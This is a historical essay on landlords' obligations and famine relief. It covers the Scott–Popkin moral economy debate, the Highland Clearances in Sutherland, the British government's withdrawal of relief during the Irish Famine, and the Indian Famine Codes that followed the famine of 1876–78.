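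Suppose a family needs 20 sacks of rice a year to live, and harvests 50 in a good year and 25 in a bad one. One landlord takes 12 sacks every year, which leaves the family 38 in the good year but only 13 in the bad one, when it starves. Another landlord takes 25 sacks in the good year and 5 in the bad one. He takes more in total, 30 sacks over the two years rather than 24, but he always leaves the family enough to eat. On Scott's theory, peasants regard the second landlord as fairer, and resent a colonial state that collects the same tax whatever the harvest.

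Samuel Popkin disagreed, arguing in *The rational peasant* (1980) that the old arrangements were "harsher and work less well than is often believed". In parts of Latin America, patrons held powers of life and death over their serfs. Markets could help peasants by giving them other landlords to work for and other buyers to sell to, and many took these chances eagerly. When the French made new land habitable in southern Vietnam, poor people rushed to settle it. On this view, a patron's generosity depended on his tenants' bargaining power, which was greater when they had somewhere else to go.

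The two theories make different predictions about what happens when population grows and a landlord has more tenants than he wants. If patrons believe in the guarantee, they should keep honouring it for some time at a real loss, even for widows and invalids who have nothing to offer in return. If they only ever gave what tenants could extract, they should give less as soon as tenants become easy to replace, and any remaining help should go to people who could still leave or make trouble.

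Estate accounts would test this better than peasants' complaints, because a tenant who wants a lower rent has reason to say that landlords were kinder in his grandfather's time. Much of Scott's argument concerns what peasants believed. According to *Moral Economy in Its Place*, he wanted to use peasants' own ideas of fairness to explain why they accepted or rejected elite power. Those ideas may explain why peasants rebelled, but they do not show that any landlord shared them.

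In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi argued that most societies have had markets for goods such as cloth and pots, but that nineteenth-century England went much further by treating land, labour and money as goods too. He called these "fictitious commodities" because nobody produces them for sale. Labour is inseparable from people's lives, and land is where they live. Selling land to the highest bidder, unlike selling pots, may leave a village with nowhere to go. Polanyi believed that no society could endure this for long, and he saw factory laws and trade unions as attempts at self-protection. His theory helps explain why duties attached to land became expensive to keep, but not whether landowners had ever felt bound by them.

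### Highland chiefs after Culloden

The Scottish Highlands are close to the test case that the dispute between Scott and Popkin requires. A clan chief traditionally let land to "tacksmen", often his relatives, who sublet it to ordinary farmers and led them in war. Many clansmen bore the chief's surname and thought of him as kin, even if the real connection was remote. They also believed that families who had served the clan had a right to live on its land, a claim known in Gaelic as *dùthchas*. The courts did not recognise this right, because the chief owned the land and most small farmers rented theirs from year to year.

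Highland chiefs had once needed their clansmen as soldiers. In 1746 the British army defeated the Jacobite rising at Culloden, and Parliament then abolished the chiefs' private courts and the tenures that tied land to military service. Houston (1986) summarises the historian Eric Hobsbawm's argument that the attack on clan life allowed owners to stop treating land as a common inheritance that the chief held for the clan. Change also required people willing to carry it out, who on many estates were professional managers.

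The break was less sudden than this suggests. The Duke of Argyll was already thinking commercially in 1737, nine years before Culloden, when he offered leases on part of his estate to the highest bidder. Many chiefs also still had uses for their people for some decades after Culloden. Landowners who raised regiments for the British army gained influence and officers' commissions for their families, and they often promised land to tenants who supplied a son. According to Undiscovered Scotland, a popular history site, the owners of the Sutherland estate raised the 93rd Regiment, which mustered in Strathnaver in August 1800.

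On the west coast and in the islands, landlords wanted workers to make kelp, an ash produced by burning seaweed and sold to manufacturers of soap and glass. They moved tenants onto crofts, small coastal plots that could not support a family without kelp wages. When many Highlanders chose to emigrate instead, landlords backed an act of 1803 that required more space and food on emigrant ships. Its supporters spoke of the passengers' welfare, but the act also raised fares and kept workers at home.

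Cheap foreign substitutes ruined the kelp trade in the 1820s, and some landlords began to encourage the emigration they had once obstructed. In 1826 Maclean of Coll, the hereditary owner of Rum, shipped about 300 of the island's people to Nova Scotia and let the land for sheep. He paid for their passage, which the law did not require, but this was also the quickest way to empty the island.

### The Sutherland removals

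The largest planned clearance took place in the far north, on the estate of the Countess of Sutherland. She had inherited it as an infant and grew up in Edinburgh. In 1785 she married the future Marquess of Stafford, one of the richest landlords in England. His fortune paid for the reorganisation of her estate, according to Glen Discovery, a local history site. The couple planned to let the inland valleys to sheep farmers and move the inhabitants to the coast.

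Donald MacLeod, a stonemason who became the tenants' best-known defender, dated the general clearance from 1807, when the estate removed about 90 families from the parishes of Farr and Lairg. He recalled that landlords in the region had treated people better in earlier, partial removals, when tenants received smaller farms elsewhere or could pay for passage abroad by selling their cattle at high prices. In 1809 the Staffords brought in two improving farmers from Moray, William Young and Patrick Sellar. According to the BBC's *The Sutherland Clearances*, the new breeds of sheep arrived in 1808, and twelve years later Sutherland had 118,000 of them.

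In 1813, tenants in Kildonan confronted sheep farmers who had come to look at the land. The most notorious evictions came the following year in Strathnaver. Sellar was the estate's factor, or manager. The historian Eric Richards notes that he was also the tenant of some of the land he was clearing. Witnesses accused him of pulling down and burning a house at Badinloskin in June 1814, from which an old woman had to be carried. She died within days. The High Court tried Sellar at Inverness in April 1816 for culpable homicide, roughly equivalent to manslaughter in English law, and the jury acquitted him.

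The evidence about Sellar's conduct is partisan. MacLeod published his account decades later and in anger, but the National Library of Scotland's *1814-20* points to corroboration for the kind of event he described, and accepts that Sellar burned roofs and that at least one death followed. Hunter (2016), in *Jim Hunter reflects on the 200 year anniversary of the trial*, also refers to deaths resulting from Sellar's methods. Sellar's acquittal shows that the prosecution failed to prove a crime to a jury made up largely of property owners, but it does not settle how the tenants suffered.

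Nobody knows exactly how many people the estate moved. Undiscovered Scotland puts the figure at some 15,000 between 1811 and 1821, which would be more than three-fifths of the county's population. The historian T. M. Devine gives a much lower figure of 6,000 to 10,000 for 1807 to 1821. The census counted a little under 24,000 people in Sutherland in both 1811 and 1821. Some families emigrated, but most of those evicted evidently stayed in the county.

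The families stayed because the Staffords' plan provided for them. Each was to have a plot on the coast and live partly by fishing, and the estate spent heavily on roads, harbours and the new village of Helmsdale. Sellar explained that the plots should be under three arable acres, enough to maintain a hard-working family but "pinched enough" to push it into fishing. Many of these people had raised cattle all their lives and had no boats. The BBC says the coastal land had little or no farming potential.

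The owners and their agents presented the new arrangement as a kindness. Sellar wrote that Lord and Lady Stafford were "pleased humanely to order" it. James Loch, the family's chief agent, argued in print that frost often ruined crops in the valleys, that the estate had repeatedly had to import meal to keep people alive, and that fishing would make them prosperous. The hunger was real, but Sellar had a personal interest in believing in the remedy, since he got a sheep farm out of it. Glen Discovery quotes a callous-sounding letter in which the Countess remarked, after seeing starving tenants, that the Scots "do not fatten like the larger breed of animals". One letter is thin evidence of a lifetime's feelings, but it makes the language of benevolence harder to take at face value.

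### Betrayal, debt and population

Historians still disagree about how much choice the landlords had. John Prebble's popular history *The Highland Clearances* (1963) described the clearances as a betrayal of clansmen by their own chiefs. Hunter's *The Making of the Crofting Community* (1976) focused on the crofters' experience and blamed landlords who took the profits of kelp and sheep while their tenants sank into poverty.

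Richards and Devine give more weight to economic pressure. The population was growing fast on poor land, potatoes allowed families to live on ever smaller plots, and after 1815 the prices of cattle and kelp fell while sheep remained profitable. Many landlords were deep in debt. Both historians doubt that kinder owners could have kept the old society going, though neither treats the removals as harmless. Devine also shows that Lowland landowners removed large numbers of cottagers and small tenants, with far less outcry. The Highland removals probably caused more outcry partly because Highland tenants believed their landlord owed them land, and partly because displaced Lowlanders could more often find work nearby.

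Debt explains the evictions on some estates much better than on others. A chief who owed more than his land earned had to raise rents or sell, though many chiefs had run up their debts by living like English aristocrats. In Sutherland, the owners could have afforded to leave people where they were because of Stafford's fortune. Population pressure helps explain why the tenants there were poor, but it doesn't explain the plan very well either, because giving the valleys to sheep left the same number of people with less land.

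Debt also led many hereditary Highland families to sell their estates in the decades after 1815, often to outsiders with no inherited tie to the tenants. A chief who kept people he no longer needed lost rent every year, and if he lost too much, he might have to sell to a less sentimental buyer. Some of the restraint among landlords may have disappeared through such sales, without any individual landlord becoming harsher. It is difficult to say how often this happened, because the families that sold had usually spent freely on themselves as well.

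### What did kinship buy the tenants?

Kinship may have delayed the removal of Highland tenants. Six decades passed between Culloden and the start of the general removals in Sutherland, and Popkin's view would lead us to expect a faster collapse if the chiefs had stopped needing people in 1746. But chiefs still needed them, because regiments and kelp made tenants valuable again, and on the kelp coasts landlords turned against their people soon after the trade failed. The delay is good evidence of kinship's influence only where an owner kept tenants he had no such use for, and those cases seldom left a record.

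The plots are better evidence, because once the wars were over an owner in Sutherland could have evicted people and given them nothing. Scottish law gave able-bodied people no right to poor relief, but the Staffords still spent large sums on resettlement. This suggests that they felt obliged to put their tenants somewhere, though it doesn't prove affection, since they also expected fishing rents in return and wanted to be known as improvers. Michael Fry, a historian critical of the betrayal story, still judged the result a "social disaster", according to Glen Discovery.

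Even this limited obligation was far from universal. In May 1845 the last families of Glencalvie in Ross-shire left their homes under an eviction order, and about 80 people camped in the churchyard at Croick because they had nowhere else to go. Families who did have plots on the coast had come to depend mainly on potatoes, and blight destroyed the crop in 1846.

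## Why did relief fail in Ireland after 1847?

Potato blight reached Ireland in 1845, a year before it ruined the Highland crop. About a third of Ireland's 8.5 million people lived almost entirely on potatoes, and farmers paid most of their labourers in potatoes rather than money, as the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda explains in *The Next World and the New World* (2018). The blight and its after-effects spoiled five harvests in a row. Economics Observatory's *The Great Irish Famine* estimates that about one million people, or 12% of the population, died and another million emigrated.

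Some circumstances favoured the victims. Ireland was a short sea crossing from Britain. Under the Act of Union of 1800 it was part of the United Kingdom, one of the richest states in the world, and sent members to its Parliament. But most of the hungry were Catholics, whom many British Protestants distrusted. In the summer of 1847 the government fed about three million people a day. It then stopped, although the famine was far from over, and historians still argue about why.

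### Maize, roads and soup

In 1845 the blight destroyed only part of the potato crop. Sir Robert Peel's Conservative government secretly bought American maize, sold it the following year to hold down food prices, and set up public works. Lord John Russell's Whigs took office in July 1846, shortly before the crop failed almost completely. According to Peter Gray's *The triumph of dogma ideology and famine relief*, Russell led a minority government whose factions agreed on little except free trade. The government therefore left the food supply mostly to merchants and offered the hungry paid work, usually on roads.

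Similar public works had helped in the shortages of 1822 and 1831, but they failed in the winter of 1846–47. The pay was too low, bad weather often stopped work, and crowding spread disease. The people most at risk were too weak to dig. One official told Russell that paying people to stay in their hovels would be far better than making them labour on a mountainside. Ó Gráda found reports of families who left their dead unburied until Sunday so that the men could attend the funeral without losing a day's wages.

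In January 1847 ministers accepted that the public works were not saving lives, and in February Parliament passed an act to set up soup kitchens. Nearly two thousand local committees bought, cooked and handed out food. At the peak they fed over a third of the population. Deaths from starvation and disease fell sharply. Part of the fall was seasonal, but Ó Gráda calls the scale of the achievement undeniable. The kitchens also cost less than the government had expected, so by August it knew it could feed Ireland and roughly what this would cost.

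### The duty passes to Irish ratepayers

Ministers had always meant the soup kitchens to be temporary. They closed nearly all of them in mid-August 1847 and left the destitute to the Irish Poor Law of 1838, which was harsher than its English model. Kinealy's *Saving the Irish Poor* points out that the law gave nobody a legal right to relief and allowed help only inside a workhouse. In June 1847 Parliament amended it so that local boards could also feed people outside the workhouses when these were full. Irish ratepayers had to pay the whole cost.

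Under the English Poor Law, too, each locality paid for its own poor, but few English parishes ever had most of their inhabitants destitute at once. If a union (the Irish poor-law district) in the far west had property worth £10,000 a year and 20,000 starving people, a rate of one shilling in the pound would raise £500, or sixpence per person. Feeding them for a year would require a rate many times higher, paid by farmers and landlords whose own income had collapsed. Richard Whately, the Anglican Archbishop of Dublin, complained in 1849 that collectors were seizing farmers' cattle to pay for the paupers, which made the farmers paupers too. He was not a neutral witness, since he had opposed this kind of poor law from the start, but the arithmetic supports his complaint.

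The amended law also contained the Gregory clause, named after William Gregory, an Irish landlord and member of Parliament. It denied relief to any tenant who held more than a quarter of an acre. A family with five acres and no potatoes could give up the farm to get food for the winter and have nothing to live on afterwards, or keep the farm and go without relief. A landlord whose tenants had stopped paying rent had good reason to hope they would give up their land, because he could then combine the empty plots into large farms. Gray calls the clause "a charter for clearance and consolidation", and most of the cabinet supported it because they wanted Irish farming to become more like English farming. In *Was the Great Irish Famine a Colonial Famine?*, Gray says that landlords removed hundreds of thousands of people in the later years of the famine.

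Local boards differed in how well they ran the workhouses. Ó Gráda compared the workhouses after allowing for the poverty of each district. In the five that did worst, the share of deaths due to hunger and related disease was 27 to 39 percentage points higher than expected. Bad management therefore also killed people, but even a well-run workhouse could not make up for the loss of the potato crop.

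In May 1849 Peter Ward, the priest of Partry in the west, wrote to the Catholic Archbishop of Dublin that 1,900 of his parishioners had died and that more than 700 families were wandering without food or shelter. The archbishop sent £1. That August nearly 900,000 people in Ireland still depended on poor relief.

### How much Britain spent

By the time the government decided to end public funding, the Treasury had spent about £8 million on Irish relief, nearly 2% of national income, according to Ó Gráda. Most of it was supposed to be a loan. The Irish Times' *Research points finger at dogma and neglect* puts the total at £9.5 million, over half of it lent, and says that Britain spent nearly £70 million on the Crimean War a few years later. These two newspaper figures are best treated as approximate. In the 1830s, Parliament had provided £20 million to compensate slaveholders.

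The war doesn't prove that £70 million was available in 1847, because a government that thinks its security is at stake will usually spend more than it would on charity, but it suggests that the country could have afforded a good deal more than it gave. The decline in spending is more revealing than the total. Read's *Ireland and the perils of fixed exchange rates* reports that the government advanced £4.1 million to Irish unions in 1846–47, £2.1 million in 1847–48, and nothing after March 1848. Treasury grants fell by 60% the following year. The potato crop failed again in 1848, so the government was withdrawing support as need increased.

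### British sympathy rises and falls

British people gave generously at first. Queen Victoria donated £2,000 in January 1847, and in March she published a letter asking her subjects to give. Anglican clergy read it out in church, and it raised £170,571. Quakers from England and Ireland travelled to the worst districts, set up kitchens and sent home descriptions of what they saw. They distributed about £200,000 in a year, and at least fifteen of them died of famine-related diseases.

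Money also came from people with little to spare. According to History Ireland's *'The Widow's Mite'* (2008), the donors included prisoners in Sing Sing jail in New York and the Choctaw, a Native American people, who sent $170. Office boys and water carriers in Calcutta had contributed in the first year of the blight. These gifts are strong evidence of sympathy, since none of the donors needed Irish labourers or feared them, and few could have expected much credit for giving.

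In October 1847 the queen published a second letter appealing for famine relief. It raised £30,167, less than a fifth of what the first had raised, and many people in Britain condemned it. Some of them thought the famine was over because blight had hardly touched the 1847 crop, but the Irish had planted few potatoes that year. A financial crash in the same month also left many donors poorer. But much of the change was due to hostility. *The Times* described the Irish as barbarous, and newspapers had suggested that reports of suffering were exaggerated. This loss of sympathy had political consequences.

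A general election in the summer of 1847 gave the Whigs and their allies a small majority, but many of the new members were middle-class radicals determined to cut spending. On 2 August Russell wrote that in British opinion his party had "done too much for Ireland and have lost elections for doing so", while people in Ireland thought the opposite. British voters could punish ministers for raising their taxes, but most of the starving could not vote because the franchise required property.

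Disorder did not help the Irish as it had sometimes helped English crowds. After agrarian violence increased in Ireland late in 1847 and nationalists attempted a rebellion in 1848, many people in Britain concluded that the Irish were ungrateful for the help they had received. The government sent troops. For an elite that feared the Irish, repressing them was cheaper than feeding them, and the elite did not have to live among them afterwards.

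Around 300,000 Irish people settled in Britain between 1841 and 1851, most of them refugees from the famine. Ó Gráda thinks the death toll would have been far higher if they had stayed at home. But they had no legal settlement in an English parish, and a law of June 1847 made it easier to send them back. Local authorities returned more than 67,000 paupers to Ireland over the next few years. They did treat the sick, partly to stop disease from spreading.

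### Protests from inside the government

Lord Clarendon became lord lieutenant, head of the government in Dublin, in July 1847. In August he told Russell that the Irish "deserve to be left to their fate" instead of living on the taxes of hardworking English people, and compared them unfavourably with "Esquimaux and New Zealanders". Within a few months he was demanding more money for the Irish. In December 1848 he attacked the Treasury for "coolly watching and applauding" what it called the operation of natural causes, and warned that their religion and charity would eventually turn English people against this policy.

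Clarendon's motives were partly practical, since he was responsible for order in Ireland and starvation made the country harder to govern. But Gray finds that he had also come under the influence of the senior Irish administrators, who received weekly reports from the workhouses and thought that saving lives had to come first. Clarendon had arrived with contempt for the victims, but being near them seems to have affected him too.

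Edward Twisleton ran the Irish Poor Law. In the spring of 1849 the government ended direct subsidies from Parliament and planned a "rate-in-aid", a tax on the less distressed Irish unions to support the bankrupt ones. Twisleton resigned because, Clarendon explained, he thought himself an "unfit agent of a policy that must be one of extermination". Twisleton told a parliamentary committee that it was a "deep disgrace" to let fellow subjects starve, and he compared the cost of saving them with the money and lives that Britain was spending on conquests in India.

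Resigning a senior post over other people's hunger is hard to explain by self-interest, but the resignation changed nothing. Russell, who had wanted to do more, lamented that the Treasury was less of an obstacle than the hostility to further aid that lay "deep in the breasts of the British people".

### Providence and free trade

Most Irish people blame Charles Trevelyan, the civil servant in charge at the Treasury. His book *The Irish Crisis*, published early in 1848, treats the famine as the beginning of a "salutary revolution", in which "Supreme Wisdom has educed permanent good out of transient evil". He believed that the potato had allowed people to live with little work, marry early and do without wages or trade. He thought its loss would force labourers to work for pay, and landlords to employ them or sell up.

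Gray argues that such beliefs governed relief policy. Many educated Protestants thought that God directed human affairs for good, so a disaster on this scale must have a purpose. Radicals of the "Manchester school", the campaigners for free trade, held that Ireland was potentially rich and that its landlords were hoarding the proceeds. Together these ideas led to a policy of refusing aid from London, on the reasoning that aid would let landlords escape their duty and refusing it would make them pay. Trevelyan, Sir Charles Wood (the Chancellor of the Exchequer) and Sir George Grey (the Home Secretary) all thought this way.

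"Laissez-faire" is therefore a misleading name for this policy. Nassau Senior and other orthodox economists opposed extending the Irish Poor Law, and Parliament extended it anyway. Trevelyan and Wood wanted to use the pressure of the poor rates to change Irish society, and were prepared to let people suffer in the process. Wood accepted that the population had to fall. In 1849 he told the Commons that it was falling through emigration and deaths, if not from starvation itself then from disease caused by lack of food.

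Wood remembered his conduct differently. Defending himself more than twenty years later, he wrote to the prime minister, William Gladstone, in 1870 that he had "begged, prayed, and urged" the Irish to help manage relief and that nobody would (quoted in *The intentions and consequences of redistributive relief policy*, Read, 2022). His claim that no Irish residents helped is false, since the soup committees depended on them, but he may well have believed it. If so, he could feel sorry for the poor and still think someone else was to blame for their deaths.

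Belief alone can't explain the timing, because the same men held the same opinions in the spring of 1847, when they agreed to the soup kitchens. Gray argues that public sympathy forced them to provide relief until the harvest, and that the election and the good crop then strengthened their position.

### Was it prejudice against the Irish?

The geographer David Nally and the historian Christine Kinealy put more weight on Ireland's position as a conquered country. In Gray's summary, Nally argues that Britain pursued a "colonial biopolitics", using the famine to reshape a subject population. The Irish politician Isaac Butt had asked in 1847 whether the government would have acted the same way if the famine had happened in Cornwall rather than Cork.

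The law partly supports this view. Irish paupers had no right to relief, unlike those in England and Scotland, although the same Parliament governed all three countries. After 1847 British politicians also insisted that taxes on Irish property pay for relief in Ireland, even though the Union had made Ireland part of the same state.

There is less evidence of racial hatred among the ministers. Gray finds racial language rare in their letters, and Clarendon's outburst is one of the few examples. Trevelyan boasted of his own Celtic ancestry and disliked the attacks in *The Times* on the Celts. His main target was the Irish gentry, most of whom descended from British settlers. Gray also doubts that an Irish government would necessarily have done better, because Finland governed itself and still suffered a devastating famine in 1867–68.

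Prejudice probably mattered more among voters than in the cabinet. Taxpayers who already thought the Irish were lazy found it easy to believe that the Irish had brought the famine on themselves. Whatever Trevelyan himself felt about Celts, these taxpayers could use his theory as a respectable reason to stop giving.

### The money panic of 1847

Charles Read, an economic historian at Cambridge, argues instead in *Laissez-faire, the Irish famine, and British financial crisis* (2015) that the government cut relief because it could not borrow the money without causing a financial panic.

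Under an act of 1844, the Bank of England had to exchange its notes for gold at a fixed rate, and could issue more notes only if it held more gold. In early 1847 gold was already leaving the country to pay for American grain. On 1 March the government introduced a bill to borrow £8 million for Irish relief. Investors feared that the government would use the money to buy food abroad with gold, and that the Bank would have no gold left for noteholders. They rushed to exchange their notes, and over £5 million in gold left the Bank in a month. By the start of April the proposed loan was about as large as the Bank's reserve.

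The government had planned to recover half the loan from Irish property, but on 16 April it announced that Irish ratepayers would repay all of it and that it would lend to the unions more slowly. Read connects this decision directly to the panic. He explains it with the "trilemma", a later economic theory that a country can't combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of money and control over its own interest rates and budget. Britain kept the first two and gave up the third. Read even says that "the gold standard, not the potato blight" was responsible for so many deaths after 1847.

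In Charles Read's account, Trevelyan was a dutiful civil servant who carried out his ministers' policy (The Irish Times, *The Great Famine in Ireland and Britain's Financial Crisis by Charles Read*, 2022), and ministers talked about free-market principles in public because admitting financial weakness would have ruined them. Their private letters were full of worry about money. Middleton (2024), reviewing Read's *The Great Famine in Ireland and Britain's financial crisis*, finds the case compelling and mentions Read's comparison with Mauritius, a British colony that faced possible famine in the same year and avoided it with different financial policies. Economics Observatory calls Read's view "somewhat controversial".

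The dates support only part of this explanation. The panic in March and April explains well why the government shifted the whole debt to Ireland. But ministers had already agreed in principle in January that the poor law would take over from emergency relief, before there was any loan bill to frighten investors. The panic also ended in October 1847, when the government allowed the Bank to exceed its limit on notes and interest rates fell. Yet aid almost disappeared in 1848, when the potatoes failed again. We would expect it to have recovered by then if fear of the markets had been the main obstacle.

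By then the government had other ways to raise money. Russell's budget of 1848 included a substantial increase in income tax, partly to meet Irish costs. Opposition defeated it, and Gray thinks Wood was not very sorry. Wood used the defeat to reject Clarendon's appeals, saying that the British people had decided to pay no more for Irish landlords. Russell then proposed a state loan, but his own cabinet blocked it. Read argues that a government without a secure majority could not force new taxes through Parliament. But that makes the limit political rather than financial, because the taxpayers had the money and did not want to spend it on Ireland.

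Ó Gráda also argues that even if ministers felt unable to borrow, nobody has shown how many people died as a result. He estimates that half of the £4.5 million the government had wasted on public works could have paid for 200,000 people to emigrate, without any further borrowing. The government refused nearly all schemes to assist emigration.

Gray concludes that Russell's government was culpably neglectful but did not intend genocide. Later research on the food supply has undermined the nationalist John Mitchel's 1860 claim that "the English created the famine" by forcing Ireland to export food that would have been enough to feed its people, although keeping more grain in Ireland might have saved lives in the winter of 1846–47 if someone had distributed it. The soup kitchens are also hard to reconcile with a plan to kill. But ministers knew what was happening because Clarendon and Twisleton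 had told them repeatedly, and several ministers chose to continue because they thought the social changes were worth it.

### Why the Highlands did not starve

The Highland potato famine began in 1846 and lasted about ten years. Trevelyan's Treasury followed much the same policy there as in Ireland and told landlords to support their own people, yet few Highlanders died. The comparison is therefore useful for judging what landlords and private donors contributed.

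Gray says charity from industrial Scotland was much larger in proportion to the need and continued for longer. Scottish landowners were also more able and willing to feed or employ their tenants or, more often, to help them emigrate. The Sutherland estate, which had emptied its valleys a generation earlier, spent £18,000 on relief, not counting wages and uncollected rent. It had no pressing need for these tenants, so this looks like restraint, although the owners were very rich and the government was pushing them to act.

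The number of people in need explains much of the difference between Ireland and the Highlands. If the whole £170,571 from the queen's first letter had gone to the three million people at the Irish soup kitchens, each would have received little more than a shilling. If there had been only 150,000 people, each would have received almost 23 shillings. Donors could therefore be equally generous to a small population and a large one, yet rescue only the small one. The Highlands were also less dependent on the potato than Ireland, and the rest of Scotland was richer and could offer work. Earlier emigration and the clearances also helped keep the death toll low, because they had left fewer people on the poorest land.

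Debt explains much of what the landlords did. Many indebted Highland families had already sold their estates to richer owners, but Irish law made such sales very slow, so bankrupt Irish families kept land they could not afford to manage. One Irish peer claimed in 1847 that his class owed about £100 million. Between 1846 and 1850, Irish landlords helped only about 22,000 people to emigrate, of the roughly one million who left during the famine and just after it.

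Not all Irish landlords were too poor to help. Lord Londonderry was one of the ten richest men in the United Kingdom. He and his wife gave £30 to their local relief committee, while he spent £150,000 renovating their Irish house. Rich Scottish landlords were not reliably kind either. John Gordon of Cluny, reputedly the richest commoner in Scotland, cleared the island of Barra so brutally in the late 1840s that some people probably died as a result. He did pay for his tenants' passage to Canada, whereas Ó Gráda remarks that most Irish landlords simply evicted theirs.

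Sympathy therefore explains part of the difference, but probably the smaller part. Scottish donors kept giving after English donors had stopped, perhaps because they saw the Highlanders as their countrymen, and some landlords spent more than their interest required. Private help was sufficient there because there were few enough victims and enough solvent people nearby. In the west of Ireland, the same amount of help would have run out within weeks, and only the Treasury could have replaced it. When the government asked the Quakers to resume their relief work after the harvest failed in 1848, they refused because they believed that only the government had the means to deal with the crisis.

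## Why did mass death in India in 1876–78 lead to the Famine Codes, and did the Codes work?

In 1873 the rains failed in Bihar, which the British governed as part of Bengal. The government imported rice from Burma, and Sir Richard Temple, who took charge of relief, sold food cheaply or gave it away on a large scale. Dreze (1988) judges in *Famine Prevention in India* that these efforts were quite effective in preventing the worst.

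They were also very expensive, because moving grain cost a lot and cheap food is hard to reserve for those who need it most. Sir George Campbell, who then governed Bengal, noticed that ships taking Bengal's rice abroad passed ships bringing rice in, and often the same ship did both. An official inquiry later complained that "life was preserved, but money was spent profusely". Three years after Bihar, Temple took charge of relief in a far larger famine and did almost the opposite.

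### The Temple wage

Drought struck southern, central and western India in 1876, and a second bad year followed. By then many small farmers had lost the cattle and tools they needed for planting, according to an essay on the history site BRANCH. By the late summer of 1877 millions were dying, especially from the lower castes.

In January 1877 Temple cut the pay on relief works in Madras and Bombay, with the support of Lord Lytton, the viceroy. Men now received one pound of grain and one anna (a sixteenth of a rupee) for a full day of hard labour, and women and working children slightly less, according to Environment & Society Portal's *Government response*. The justification was that higher pay might make people dependent on relief. A pound of grain provides about 1,600 calories, roughly half of what a man needs for a day of digging and carrying, so he had to buy the rest with his anna at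 famine prices.

Several officials objected. Surgeon-Major W. R. Cornish of Madras had published a study of southern Indian diets and prison rations in 1864, so he could dispute the wage as an expert. *Inaccurate Conceptions* (Hall-Matthews 2008) describes how Cornish and Temple argued over the wage and the number of deaths. Attacks on free-market doctrine failed in these years, but critics who challenged particular policies with evidence did better, because the government trusted statistics so much. Indian newspapers used the figures against it, and one, *Dnyan Prakash*, praised Cornish for publishing opinions that were "sure to create a sensation in England". The government soon abandoned the one-pound ration, although relief wages remained very low.

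Estimates of the deaths run from 5.55 million to 8.2 million. Maharatna (1992), in *The Demography of Indian Famines*, explains that the lower figures add up official estimates for only the areas the government had declared to be in famine. His own estimate of 8.2 million covers all of India. He compared registered death rates with the average for the preceding five years, then multiplied the excess by 1.74 because clerks had recorded little more than half of all deaths.

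People in Britain and India gave money to the Indian Famine Relief Fund. Its honorary secretary, Digby, wrote a two-volume account of the disaster, *The Famine Campaign in Southern India* (1878). In the preface to the first volume, he wrote that public meetings had called on the government to make another such calamity impossible. He believed the British people had plenty of sympathy but needed accurate information for it to do any good.

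### What the Famine Commission decided

In January 1878 the Secretary of State for India ordered a commission to collect information that might help future officials limit such famines. It had Indian members, but they did not help draft the report. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament in March 1880 that the commissioners were writing it in England and that the Indian members had excused themselves because of the climate. He added that the whole commission had agreed on the main points before anyone left India.

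The commissioners first asked who starved. They found that in most Indian famines, food was on sale even in the worst districts. The main victims were farm labourers, who lost their wages when drought stopped work in the fields, and village craftsmen, who lost their customers. An official named Baird Smith had already concluded in 1861 that these were "rather famines of work than of food". If so, lowering the price of grain would not be enough, because labourers who earned nothing still couldn't buy it.

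The commissioners also opposed most government trading in grain. They held much the same free-market views that had guided Trevelyan's Treasury during the Irish famine, and feared that private merchants would stop bringing grain if they had to compete with the state. The majority preferred to give people money and let merchants bring the food. Two members, James Caird and H. E. Sullivan, dissented and wanted the government to keep large stocks of grain.

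That left the problem of deciding who should get the money. Officials could not investigate millions of households, so the commission wanted a test that would make people who could manage without relief stay away. Dreze describes four that the British had tried:

- Under the distance test, people had to travel a long way for relief.
- Under the residence test, they had to live in a poorhouse or at the worksite.
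- Some kitchens gave out only cooked meals, which many Hindus would not eat if people of another caste had prepared them.
- Under the labour test, people had to do hard manual work for a subsistence wage.

The English workhouse had required both residence and labour. In India the residence and distance tests were dangerous, because people left home only when they were already very weak, and some died rather than go. Kitchens were hard to run for a scattered population. The commission therefore chose the labour test for anyone fit to work. The much smaller number who were not would get free relief after local officials had checked their circumstances.

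The commission called relief a "paramount duty of the State", partly because the government was in effect the landlord of Indian farmers. But the commission distrusted free relief, because it thought that villagers already felt obliged to help one another and that generous handouts would destroy the habit. Dreze finds that such customary help had done little to protect the poor during famines.

### How a Famine Code worked

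The commission attached a draft code to its report, and each province adapted it during the 1880s. The resulting Famine Codes were manuals that told officials how to detect a famine and respond to it. Before then, an official might learn of a famine only when starving people wandered into town, and set up relief works too late to save them.

The Codes gave local officials duties even in ordinary years, so that they would notice when the rains failed and distress was approaching. Grain prices were one warning sign, and the commission thought they roughly trebled in a very great scarcity. But it warned against relying on prices. In 1860–61 they rose higher in Moradabad than in almost any other district of its region, yet the farming population suffered comparatively little.

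If the signs were bad, officials opened test works, where a small number of people could earn a very low wage. A large turnout suggested that people had no better way to get food. Local administrators could then declare a famine, which entitled the district to full relief.

The government now had to offer work to everyone who asked for it, within a reasonable distance of home. People dug canals and built roads for a cash wage that was supposed to buy enough food to live on. Those who couldn't work got money, grain or cooked food. The government also postponed or cancelled land revenue (the tax on farmland) and lent farmers money for food and seed. Other chapters of the Codes covered children's kitchens, cattle, police and medical care.

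The success of the relief works depended almost entirely on the wage. Too high a wage would attract people who had other jobs, but if it was too low, people left and died, and officials could mistake their absence for a sign that they did not need help. Free relief was open to fraud because officials had to trust what people told them. According to a reply in the *Compilation of Replies to Questions Circulated by The Famines Commission*, nobody could check how many secluded women lived in a house except by asking the head of the household, who gained by exaggerating.

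In 1878 the government also introduced new taxes to insure against the cost of future famines. It did not keep the money in a separate reserve, and critics soon complained that the government had spent it on war in Afghanistan.

### The test of 1896–1900

Between 1880 and 1896 several local crops failed without causing a major famine. Then drought ruined harvests across much of the country in 1896–97 and again in 1899–1900, and millions died each time. Maharatna took the official totals below from two earlier studies. The dash means that neither study gave a figure.

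| Famine | Official totals (millions of deaths) | Maharatna's estimates (millions of deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| 1876–78 | 5.55–6.1 | 8.2 |
| 1896–97 | 5.15 | 2.6–4.1 |
| 1899–1900 | 3.25 | 3.0–4.4 |
| 1907–08 | — | 2.1–3.2 |

Maharatna's estimates show that the death toll had fallen by at least half by 1896–97, but the official totals show almost no fall. Neither set corrects for the severity of the droughts, and Dreze says the crop failures of the late 1890s were the worst of the century. The Codes may therefore have saved more lives than the table suggests, though they did not do what the commission had hoped.

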